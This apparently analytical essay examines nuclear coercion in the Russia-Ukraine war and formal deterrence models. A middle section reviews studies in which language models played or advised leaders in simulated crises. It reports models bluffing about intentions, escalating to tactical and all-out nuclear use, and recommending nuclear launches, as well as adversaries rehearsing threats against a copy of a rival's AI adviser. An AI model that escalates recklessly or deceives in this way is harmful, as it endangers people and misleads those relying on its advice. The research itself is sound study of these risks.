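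The challenger could build something similar by giving the submarines batteries too small to take them more than a few kilometres from the island. The submarines would still be impossible to recall, but a garrison that left would be safe from them without having to trust anyone. A foreign inspector could also check the size of a battery much more easily than a line of code. This works because the demand is to leave a place. If the challenger wanted the defender to change a policy or give up a weapons programme, compliance wouldn't take anyone out of range.

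### The Oreshnik strikes

Russia's use of the Oreshnik missile shows how hard it is to attach a demand to a frightening weapon. The Oreshnik can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The United States identified it as a modified RS-26 Rubezh, a prototype intercontinental missile, according to OSW's *Kremlin escalates threats against the West* (2024).

Russia first fired an Oreshnik missile, without a nuclear warhead, at a missile factory in Dnipro on 21 November 2024. Ukraine had just begun firing American ATACMS missiles at targets inside Russia, after President Biden changed his policy to allow this. American officials linked that change to the arrival of North Korean troops on Russia's side, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Russia launched an intercontinental missile in an attack*.

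In *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation*, Putin (2024) called the launch a combat test in response to NATO's "aggressive actions". He said Russia was entitled to attack military sites in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against military sites in Russia. After complaining about American missile plans in Europe and Asia, he also said that whether Russia deployed more missiles of this class would depend on what the United States and its allies did. He thus linked one weapon to at least two grievances and set no deadline for resolving either. A Western government that stopped the strikes on Russia would not have known whether the missile deployments would go ahead anyway.

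Russia took more care to avoid a misunderstanding. The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had notified the United States thirty minutes before the launch (DW, 2024). The warning made it less likely that anyone would mistake the missile for a nuclear attack, but it also removed some of the risk that might have put pressure on Washington.

Analysts disagreed about the purpose of the missile strike. One told Novaya Gazeta Europe (*The empire strikes back*, 2024) that Russia wanted to remind the West that the same missile could carry a nuclear warhead. Another saw it as retaliation for the ATACMS strikes and thought the missile had failed to hit the factory's underground workshops.

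The White House replied, "We will not be deterred here" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024), and Ukraine kept firing American missiles into Russia. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had been blocking such strikes for months, which looks more like a concession. But Trump had condemned Biden's decision to allow them before taking office, and might have reversed it even if Russia had never fired the Oreshnik. Ukraine was firing ATACMS into Russia again by November.

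The second strike hit the Lviv region on the night of 8–9 January 2026. Moscow had just rejected a European plan for security guarantees and called any European peacekeepers in Ukraine a "legitimate target", according to Euronews (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Claims Oreshnik Missile Struck Aircraft Repair Plant in Lviv Region* (2026) reported that Russia's stated reason was retaliation for a drone attack on Putin's residence at Valdai, which Ukraine denied and the United States didn't believe had happened. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) judged that the strike was probably a signal to the governments negotiating the guarantees. If so, it didn't make them drop the idea, since European troops were still rehearsing a post-war mission in November.

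Russia used its Oreshnik missile for the third time on 24 May 2026, against Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv. Michigan Public's *Russia pounds Kyiv in powerful drone and missile attack* (2026) reports that Putin had ordered retaliation for a drone strike on a college in occupied Starobilsk, where Russia said at least 21 people had died. Ukraine said it had hit a headquarters of a Russian drone unit. The day after the Oreshnik strike, Russia announced "systematic" strikes on arms factories and "decision-making centres" in Kyiv, and its foreign minister spoke to the American secretary of state, according to OSW (2026). Zelensky called for Russia to face consequences. *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by September a Russian lawmaker was threatening a fourth Oreshnik strike in revenge for a Ukrainian naval drone attack on Sochi.

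Ukraine had evidently not stopped attacking Russia. Russia officially explained each launch as a response to something Ukraine or its allies had supposedly done, which is a weak way to make a demand, especially when the target denies having done it. Repetition may also have made the missile less frightening. In 2024 nobody outside Russia knew what an Oreshnik launch might lead to, but by the third launch, the first two had not led to nuclear war.

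### Burevestnik and Poseidon

On 26 October 2025, Russia announced that it had flown the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, about 14,000 kilometres. Three days later, Putin announced a test of Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Plans for a Trump-Putin summit in Budapest had just collapsed, and on 22 October the United States had sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies.

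The Burevestnik flight took place on 21 October, the day before the sanctions, and a test like that takes a long time to prepare, so only the announcement could have been Russia's response to them. When Putin first presented both weapons in 2018, he described them as ways of getting past American missile defences. In October 2025, his spokesman said that Russia was looking after its own security and that the Burevestnik test shouldn't strain relations with Washington.

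The most visible result of Russia's weapons displays was another round of nuclear gestures. Trump said Putin should be ending the war instead of testing missiles. On 30 October he ordered the United States to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary later said that no nuclear explosions were planned. Putin then told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian nuclear tests.

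Trump refused Ukraine's request for long-range Tomahawk missiles on 17 October, before the tests. A better candidate for a concession is the 28-point American peace plan that leaked in November. It would have required Ukraine to give up the rest of the Donetsk region, limit the size of its army and stay out of NATO. Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev had discussed the ideas behind it with American officials in Florida on 24–26 October, the same weekend that Russia announced the Burevestnik flight. But Trump had wanted a quick settlement for months, Russia had long been making these demands, and there is no public evidence that the weapons changed the plan.

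Russia's tests of Poseidon and Burevestnik were not well suited to winning concessions. Both weapons are meant for retaliation after a nuclear attack, and Russia could already threaten such retaliation convincingly. The tests created no continuing danger that Russia could offer to end, and Russia named no concession that would prevent further tests.

### The strike on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, the day before Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps ten of those.

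Ukrainian officials said the bombers were a target because Russia used them to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Zelensky also said that feeling its losses would push Russia towards diplomacy. He said the operation had taken eighteen months to prepare, so Ukraine can't have designed it for the Istanbul meeting, although it could have chosen the date with the meeting in mind.

The negotiators met for just over an hour. They agreed to exchange sick, wounded and young prisoners, and the bodies of 6,000 soldiers from each side. Russia refused an unconditional ceasefire, which was Ukraine's main demand, and called in a memorandum for Ukraine to withdraw from four regions. The prisoner exchange is hard to credit to the strike, because the previous round in May had already produced an exchange of a thousand prisoners from each side. On 4 June Putin told Trump that Russia would have to respond,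 and two days later Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles.

The strike was dangerous because the bombers it hit are also part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg warned that the risk of escalation was rising sharply. But most of its value to Ukraine came from brute force, since the destroyed aircraft could no longer fire missiles, whatever Russia decided. To coerce Russia, Ukraine needed to threaten more such strikes, but its use of trucks depended on surprise, and Russia would now be searching trucks and moving its bombers.

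Ukraine may also have been signalling to Washington. Trump had told Zelensky in February that he didn't "have the cards", and the strike was a good way to show otherwise. It might then have helped Ukraine in its dealings with the United States without winning anything from Russia.

### Why the timing proves so little

Attacks around the time of talks are very common in this war, and three reports from the autumn of 2026 describe examples. Russian strikes killed seven people after an American envoy met Putin (Euronews, *Russian strikes kill 7 in Ukraine after US envoy meets Putin*, 2026). Both sides hit energy sites just after the United States announced new talks in the United Arab Emirates (Cook, *Ukraine and Russia bombard each other hours after peace talks agreed*, 2026). Ballistic missiles then struck Kyiv hours after peace talks ended (Fenbert, *Russia attacks Kyiv with ballistic missiles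 hours after peace talks end*, 2026).

Some attacks would fall close to meetings even if nobody planned it. If large attacks came at random, once every four days on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one within two days of any given meeting. Zelensky linked the attack that Cook describes to the American midterm elections instead of the talks, and the approach of winter would explain an attack on power stations equally well. The Oreshnik strikes are much rarer, so their timing deserves more attention, but Russia has rarely gone long without a diplomatic event that a strike could coincide with.

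Governments also hide what they concede. President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, and his former officials denied it for twenty-five years. During that time, anyone studying the crisis would have given too much credit to American threats. Even with the Soviet archives partly open, scholars disagree about what persuaded Khrushchev to settle. Pauly sides with a minority who think Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba mattered more to him than the removal of the Jupiters.

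The hardest problem is that nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the display. Russia might have conceded either more or less in Istanbul if its bombers had been intact. With enough cases, the differences between talks would average out, but there will never be enough. Raising the chance of a concession from 20% to 30% would be a large effect, but a researcher would need roughly 300 rounds of talks with a display and 300 without to detect it reliably, even if governments chose at random when to stage one.

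Records of what the target's leaders said to each other would be more useful than a longer list of dates. Pauly had such records for Iraq only because American forces captured them after the 2003 invasion.

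## When AI systems advise or play the leaders

A language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can play the leader of a threatened country in a simulated crisis and write out its reasoning every turn. Historians may wait decades to read what real leaders said to each other in such a crisis. The model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice, but researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail at a time.

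Defence ministries have also begun to use these models for analysis and planning. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They include Russia, India and Pakistan, which Schwartz and Horowitz left off their shorter list. A model can still shape the assessments and options that reach a leader. If the model advising a threatened leader never recommends giving way, a coercer can keep raising the danger without getting closer to a concession.

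Rivera, Schneider and colleagues tested five models in simulated crises among eight countries in an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

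### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behave in a long crisis, where each side can build or ruin a reputation. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional powers based loosely on those of the early Cold War. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

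Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time, from thirty options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

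Each option had a score, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which raised the chosen action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

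### What the threats achieved

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions after which he could observe the opponent's next move, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. They de-escalated after 18% of the actions that reached the tactical threshold, meaning the actual use of a nuclear weapon on a military target or anything higher. (An appendix to the paper gives 14% for that threshold, or 4 cases out of 28.) Explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" did about as well as nuclear-level actions overall, with 27% of 285 threats followed by a de-escalation.

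These figures set a lower bar for success than the rates of 18% to 31% that scholars have estimated for American threats, though the numbers look similar. An American threat had to win a concession to count as a success, whereas Payne's models only had to choose something less violent than before. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action a model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

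The 25% de-escalation rate also needs to be compared with the rate after conventional attacks. If the two were the same, nuclear threats made no difference in either direction. Payne's stronger claim is that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and the complete absence of concessions supports at least the part about compliance.

Believable threats didn't help much either. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust, but at middle levels it exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 was also highly credible in open-ended games, but its opponents believed it would hold back, so they attacked.

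### Two figures of 95%

Reports of the study often quote a figure of 95%, which can refer to either of two findings. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games and, in a later section, that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Each figure presumably means 20 games out of 21. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the signalling figure in its headline and the tactical use figure in a quotation from Payne.

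Payne also writes that tactical use was less common than signalling, which is true of individual players. Depending on the model, a player crossed the tactical threshold in 64% to 86% of its games and signalled in 93% to 100%. The 95% figure is higher than the players' rates of tactical use because it counts every game in which either side made at least one strike.

The share of moves that used nuclear weapons is much smaller still. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted online, reads Payne's chart as showing that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or anything stronger in at most 11% of its actions. Someone who hears that AI "used nuclear weapons 95% of the time" will probably imagine a much higher share.

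### What a deadline did

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of forty turns. The other twelve had deadlines of twelve to twenty turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 won, 0 lost | 2 won, 4 lost | 8 won, 4 lost |
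| GPT-5.2 | 0 won, 4 lost | 6 won, 2 lost | 6 won, 6 lost |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 won, 3 lost | 3 won, 5 lost | 4 won, 8 lost |

GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then struck a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

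There were few games, but the results are unlikely to be pure luck. Against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all three of its wins would fall in the deadline games would be 1 in 20.

It is less clear whether the deadline itself was responsible, because the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways. In one, the models were told that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would end the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

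Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of a known deadline on its own in a much simpler game. Two models chose each round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing. War ended 65% of games when the models didn't know how long the game would last, and all 80 games when they knew there would be exactly ten rounds.

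Game theory predicts that players will attack when they know which round is last. Nobody can be punished for attacking in the last round, so both players should attack then. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. The result means that a known end date can make language models more dangerous, but it is not a sign of a bias peculiar to them. When there was no known end date, letting the models message each other reduced the share of games ending in war to 42.5%.

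This complicates compellence, which usually requires a deadline. In the island crisis, an ultimatum might persuade a human leader to evacuate the garrison, but an adviser like GPT-5.2 might tell that leader on the final day that striking first is the only alternative to defeat.

### Accidents that frightened nobody

Payne's accident rule is the closest thing in the tournament to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Under this rule, a model that chose a "final nuclear warning", the option just below all-out war, ran a 5% to 15% risk of starting an all-out war by accident.

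In Schelling's theory, the shared risk of losing control should frighten the other side into giving way. In Payne's games, models took their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. No model told its opponent that an accident had been unintended, although the prompts invited models to consider doing so. An opponent who mistakes an accident for a decision sees aggression rather than a shared loss of control.

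The accident rule also explains both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. The online critique objects that accidents could only make things worse and that there were 46 of them in 21 games. Payne's totals still count the accidental outcomes as the models' own actions.

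The critique also questions Payne's contrast between GPT-5.2, which he describes as willing to reach all-out war, and Claude, which he credits with a firm ceiling just below it. Claude may have stayed below all-out war partly by luck. It reached the level of threatening cities ten times, and an accident that raised the level by two or more steps from there would have meant all-out war. If each of those actions had a 10% chance of an accident, and jumps of one, two and three steps were equally likely, the chance that none would accidentally lead to all-out war was only about 50%.

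The tournament has a deeper problem as a test of brinkmanship. In Schelling's rowing boat, both people could drown, but in the tournament disaster wasn't clearly shared. Payne's rules treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win on territory.

### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, accept that such games can reveal how models behave but deny that they reveal much about people. They see a wargame as a way of studying human judgment under pressure, which a game without humans can't do. This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but a weaker one to using them to predict what a model would advise a president to do.

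Panda and Reddie blame the models' escalation on the texts they were trained on. Schelling, Kahn and their successors wrote at length about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained only on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

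This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models that presumably learned from much the same books behaved very differently. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. He thinks this made the model reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. The earlier study by Rivera and colleagues fits this idea. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), the model that escalated most in that study was the only one that had not gone through this stage.

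*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that escalation by AI players may come from how the game is set up. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear launches soon followed.

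League and Dawson acknowledge that three cases with a few runs each can't establish much. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once. Players set their own goals, and they could write any move instead of choosing from a menu.

Powell's formula for resolve helps show why the set-up could matter so much. If submitting costs the defender in the island crisis only the island, the highest risk of war it will accept is about 1%. If submitting would also bring down the government, a loss of 500, the limit rises to about 50%. If submitting means annihilation, which is as bad as the war itself, the limit is 100%. Any human or machine that believed Payne's most alarming scenarios should therefore never have conceded.

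Payne's models also did not concede in scenarios that were only about alliances and prestige, and the formula explains this less well. But under the rules of those games, a side that withdrew lost ground and got no settlement in return.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the possible causes. It would use one fixed version of one model and a single scenario. Players would either receive a goal or set their own, and would either choose moves from a menu or write them freely. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs for each of the four combinations, a researcher would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 50% to 70%.

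If nuclear use rose only when players received a goal, the results of earlier studies would reflect the studies' rules more than the models. High nuclear use in all four groups would more likely come from the model or its training. Someone must also decide what each freely written move achieves. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) warns that when a language model judges moves as well as making them, its wording determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. The experiment would therefore need the same referee for every group.

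Even if League and Dawson's explanation proved clearly right, it would be only partly reassuring about coercion. A challenger by definition has a goal, and their third case is the one that resembles the island crisis. But a government can choose how to describe its goal to its adviser, and "keep the island" might produce very different advice from "protect the garrison without a war".

### Newer tests

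Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and each model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

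This is far less nuclear use than in Payne's tournament, but the two tests are hard to compare because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, with no opponent, no earlier turns and no territory to lose. They also had no human experts answer the same questions, so there is no human baseline for judging whether 22% is high. They worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal.

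GPT-5.2 looked much less cautious in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch at least 93% of the time, even when its side was already winning comfortably. The prompt described the task as a board game, said the leadership expected to win, and mentioned no civilians. The game involved no shared danger, so it doesn't test brinkmanship, but it shows that GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

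The most direct test of coercion is Adl and Williams's *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American efforts to acquire Greenland. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, all eight models became more escalatory and the chance of a peaceful outcome halved. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of games.

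### Making an adviser more cautious

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is premature because simple changes can reduce escalation. They repeated part of the game that Rivera and colleagues designed, with eight countries, fourteen simulated days and 27 possible actions. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran the game ten times with each setting.

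One change was to the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The others added a few dozen words to the prompt.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
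| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, though the ten original runs had included only about six. This instruction worked much better than telling the model what scholars have learned about escalation.

Other researchers have found similar effects. Adl and Williams brought escalation back to nearly its normal level with prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched a nuclear attack in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and human lives, although neither was in the prompt.

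These changes are easy to make and easy to undo. Elbaum and Panter also used only one small model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A government would care a great deal about achieving its goals, and an adviser that always looks for a way out would make it easy to coerce. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games, and it lost every one it played against the other two models.

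### Threatening a government that has such an adviser

Suppose the challenger in the island crisis thinks there is an even chance that the defender's leader, deciding alone, would concede. The challenger values the island at 20, so an even chance of getting it is worth 10, and the challenger should accept at most about a 1% risk of nuclear war. The leader then starts using an adviser that never recommends conceding, and follows its advice three times out of five. The chance of a concession falls to 20%, which is worth 4 to the challenger, and the most risk it should accept falls to about 0.4%. The defender will tolerate more risk than that, so the challenger should not send its boats.

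The stubborn adviser makes the defender less likely to concede, but this will deter only a challenger that knows about it. A challenger that doesn't know will send the boats and wait for a concession that is much less likely than it thinks, exposing both sides to more danger. If the challenger has a similar adviser, both advisers may tell their governments every day to hold firm.

Leaders can ignore the advice, but Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could make independent judgment harder in a crisis by amplifying leaders' psychological blind spots and overwhelming them with information. The experiments on language models provide almost no evidence on this, because no human leader took part in them. Schwartz and Horowitz found that British MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat, but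 nobody has tested how they would respond if a language model advised them to stand firm.

### Predicting a rival's adviser

Before a crisis, a challenger could run the island scenario thousands of times on a copy of the defender's AI model and look for the threats that worked. Spying has never given a state an exact copy of a human adviser to practice on. League and Dawson expect states that know which models their adversaries use, and for which problems, to have an advantage.

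In Payne's tournament, Claude predicted its opponents' moves more accurately than the other models did, and in open-ended games it took advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint. A challenger that expected such restraint would have reason to avoid deadlines and take small steps. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an open-ended game, one side slowly lost territory for forty turns, and neither side ever went beyond nuclear signalling. The losing side would have been very vulnerable to salami tactics.

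The same predictions failed badly when there was a deadline. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings because GPT-5.2 had a record of not following through, and Gemini lost both times. A rehearsal is therefore useful only if it closely matches the real crisis. Small details can also change the advice. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested whether a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would launch a strike that saved 1,000 of its own side's civilians but killed 1,000 of the enemy's. It chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, did not show this pattern.

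Models can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The challenger could estimate how likely each answer was by running the model more times, but could not know which one the defender's leader would see.

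Even the likelihood that a defender's AI adviser will recommend a nuclear strike is hard to measure when the stakes are this high. In the game of chicken, each driver's break-even point was a 1% chance that the other would hold firm. To be 95% confident that the adviser recommends a strike less than 1% of the time, a challenger would have to run the scenario about 300 times without getting that recommendation once. The challenger would also need the defender's private instructions and secret intelligence reports, since a model given different documents may recommend something different.

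The defender would have good reason to keep all this secret, or to let the challenger steal the wrong version. It could also raise its adviser's temperature to make it harder to predict, but in Elbaum and Panter's experiment the highest temperature produced the most escalation.

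## Deterrence when both sides keep adding capabilities

A government that suspects its rival of rehearsing against its AI adviser, or of hunting its submarines, will usually add capabilities in response, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Deterrence may not improve, even though each addition is meant to make the other side more reluctant to fight. Peter Schram's *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* gives two reasons. Stronger forces can make a war longer and therefore more dangerous, and the danger can frighten the defender as well as the challenger.

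### Why evenly matched forces are dangerous

In Schram's model, the defender first chooses how strong a force to build. The challenger then decides whether to move against the defender. If it does, the defender gives way or fights. A war ends when one side wins conventionally, or when an accident or misjudgement turns it into a nuclear exchange. Schram assumes that the nuclear danger grows with time, since each extra week of fighting brings more false alarms and more attacks on the wrong command post. He also assumes that evenly matched forces fight for longer, because neither side has a reason to quit early.

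The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

*n* / (*n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, α sets how quickly conventional wars end, and *n* is "nuclear instability", the rate at which a war turns nuclear. Suppose *n* is 0.01 and α is 0.05. Between equals, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so the chance is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the war is shorter and the chance falls to about 1.8%. It is also 1.8% if the defender has only a 10% chance, because a defender that weak loses quickly. A weak defender that arms until it equals the challenger therefore more than doubles the nuclear danger of a war between them, and has to keep arming well past equality to bring it down again.

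Doubling *n* raises the danger between equals to about 9.1%. Schram expects several things to raise *n*, including automated launch decisions, larger arsenals, local commanders who can launch, and fighting near nuclear facilities.

In Powell's model, adding force always increases the danger, so the model predicts restraint. Schram's model can also explain why nuclear-armed states sometimes use overwhelming force. In November 1956, 30,000 Soviet troops crushed the revolution in Budapest in about eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans had possibly not had time to intervene. In 2019, India removed the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and sent at least 40,000 more soldiers and police there. When opponents pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, to respond, he asked whether they wanted him to go to war. Both cases fit Schram's model, but Moscow and Delhi also had many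 reasons unrelated to nuclear risk to overwhelm local resistance.

### More danger can weaken the defender

In the model, deterrence requires the challenger to expect to lose more than it gains from a war and to believe that the defender would fight one. Extra nuclear danger raises the challenger's expected losses but makes it harder to believe that the defender would fight.

Schram's formulas give the minimum chance of winning, *p*, that the defender needs to meet each requirement. The challenger stays away from a defender it expects to fight if *p* is at least α*v*/(*c* + *nN*), where *v* is what the challenger would gain, *c* is its cost of fighting per month and *N* is its loss in a nuclear war. The defender is willing to fight if *p* is at least 1 − α*v*/(*c* + *nN*), calculated with the defender's own values.

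In the island crisis, the island is worth 10 to the defender and 20 to the challenger, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Suppose each side loses 1 per month of fighting and α is again 0.05, so a war between equals lasts about five months.

| Nuclear instability (*n*) | Chance that a war between equals turns nuclear | Chance of winning at which the challenger stays away | Chance of winning at which the defender will fight | What deterrence requires |
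|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.00025 | 0.12% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.0005 | 0.25% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 9% | 95% | 95% |

With no nuclear risk, the challenger would fight any defender that wasn't certain to win. A small risk makes the challenger much easier to deter. Above 0.25%, however, the main obstacle to deterrence is the defender's own reluctance to fight. In the last row, the challenger would want to avoid a war even against a defender with a 10% chance of winning, but it can take the island anyway, because no defender with less than a 95% chance would fight for it. If forces that strong cost more than the island is worth, the defender won't buy them.

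Schram expects added danger to help deterrence where both sides care a great deal about what is at stake, as NATO and the Soviet Union did about West Germany, and to hurt it where neither cares much. He suggests that tactical nuclear weapons could have backfired on the United States in Vietnam by making Americans less willing to fight there at all.

In this model, more nuclear instability always leads to fewer wars. But some wars are avoided because the defender gives up what it would otherwise have fought for, so judging deterrence by the number of wars would overstate how well it works.

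### When the challenger arms too

In Schram's model, only the defender can arm, and he acknowledges that letting the challenger arm too would sometimes undermine the results. This is the model's most important limitation when both states keep adding capabilities.

Suppose the defender in the earlier example raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90%, which cuts the danger of a nuclear exchange from 4.8% to 1.8%. The challenger then buys enough capability to restore equality, and the danger returns to 4.8% despite both sides' spending. If they also automate parts of their launch procedures to keep up with each other's faster weapons, and *n* doubles, the danger rises to 9.1%.

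*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar build-up during the Cold War, when the superpowers built larger weapons, put more warheads on each missile and improved their defences until the resulting instability pushed them into arms control. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

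The security dilemma would give the challenger a reason to respond even if the defender wanted only to be left alone, because a force with a 90% chance of holding this island would probably be good at taking the next one. According to Trinkunas and Lin, a state that fears for its second-strike forces may plan to launch on warning or give field commanders authority to launch. Either response would raise *n* for both sides, because a war can turn nuclear through either side's mistakes.

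In Schram's model, a short war also counts as a safe one. He leaves for later research whether a heavier first blow or faster decisions might themselves be dangerous. An AI-directed attack that destroyed an army in two days would score well on his formula, even though the losing government might spend those two days deciding whether to use its nuclear weapons.

### Showing a weapon or hiding it

Schram's defender can prove its resolve by buying more forces than a less determined state would pay for. This works because the challenger can see the forces and can't remove them. A flaw in the challenger's software doesn't work this way, because the challenger can't fear the flaw without knowing about it, and can repair it once it knows.

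Suppose the defender knows of a flaw that gives it an 80% chance of disabling all sixty boats, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the boats will come. If it keeps the flaw secret, it has a 10% chance of losing the island. If it reveals the flaw and the challenger repairs it, the defender will lose the island whenever the boats still come. Revealing the flaw therefore makes sense only if it cuts the chance of their coming from 50% to below 10%. This calculation leaves out the danger of a fight at sea, which would give the defender more reason to reveal the flaw.

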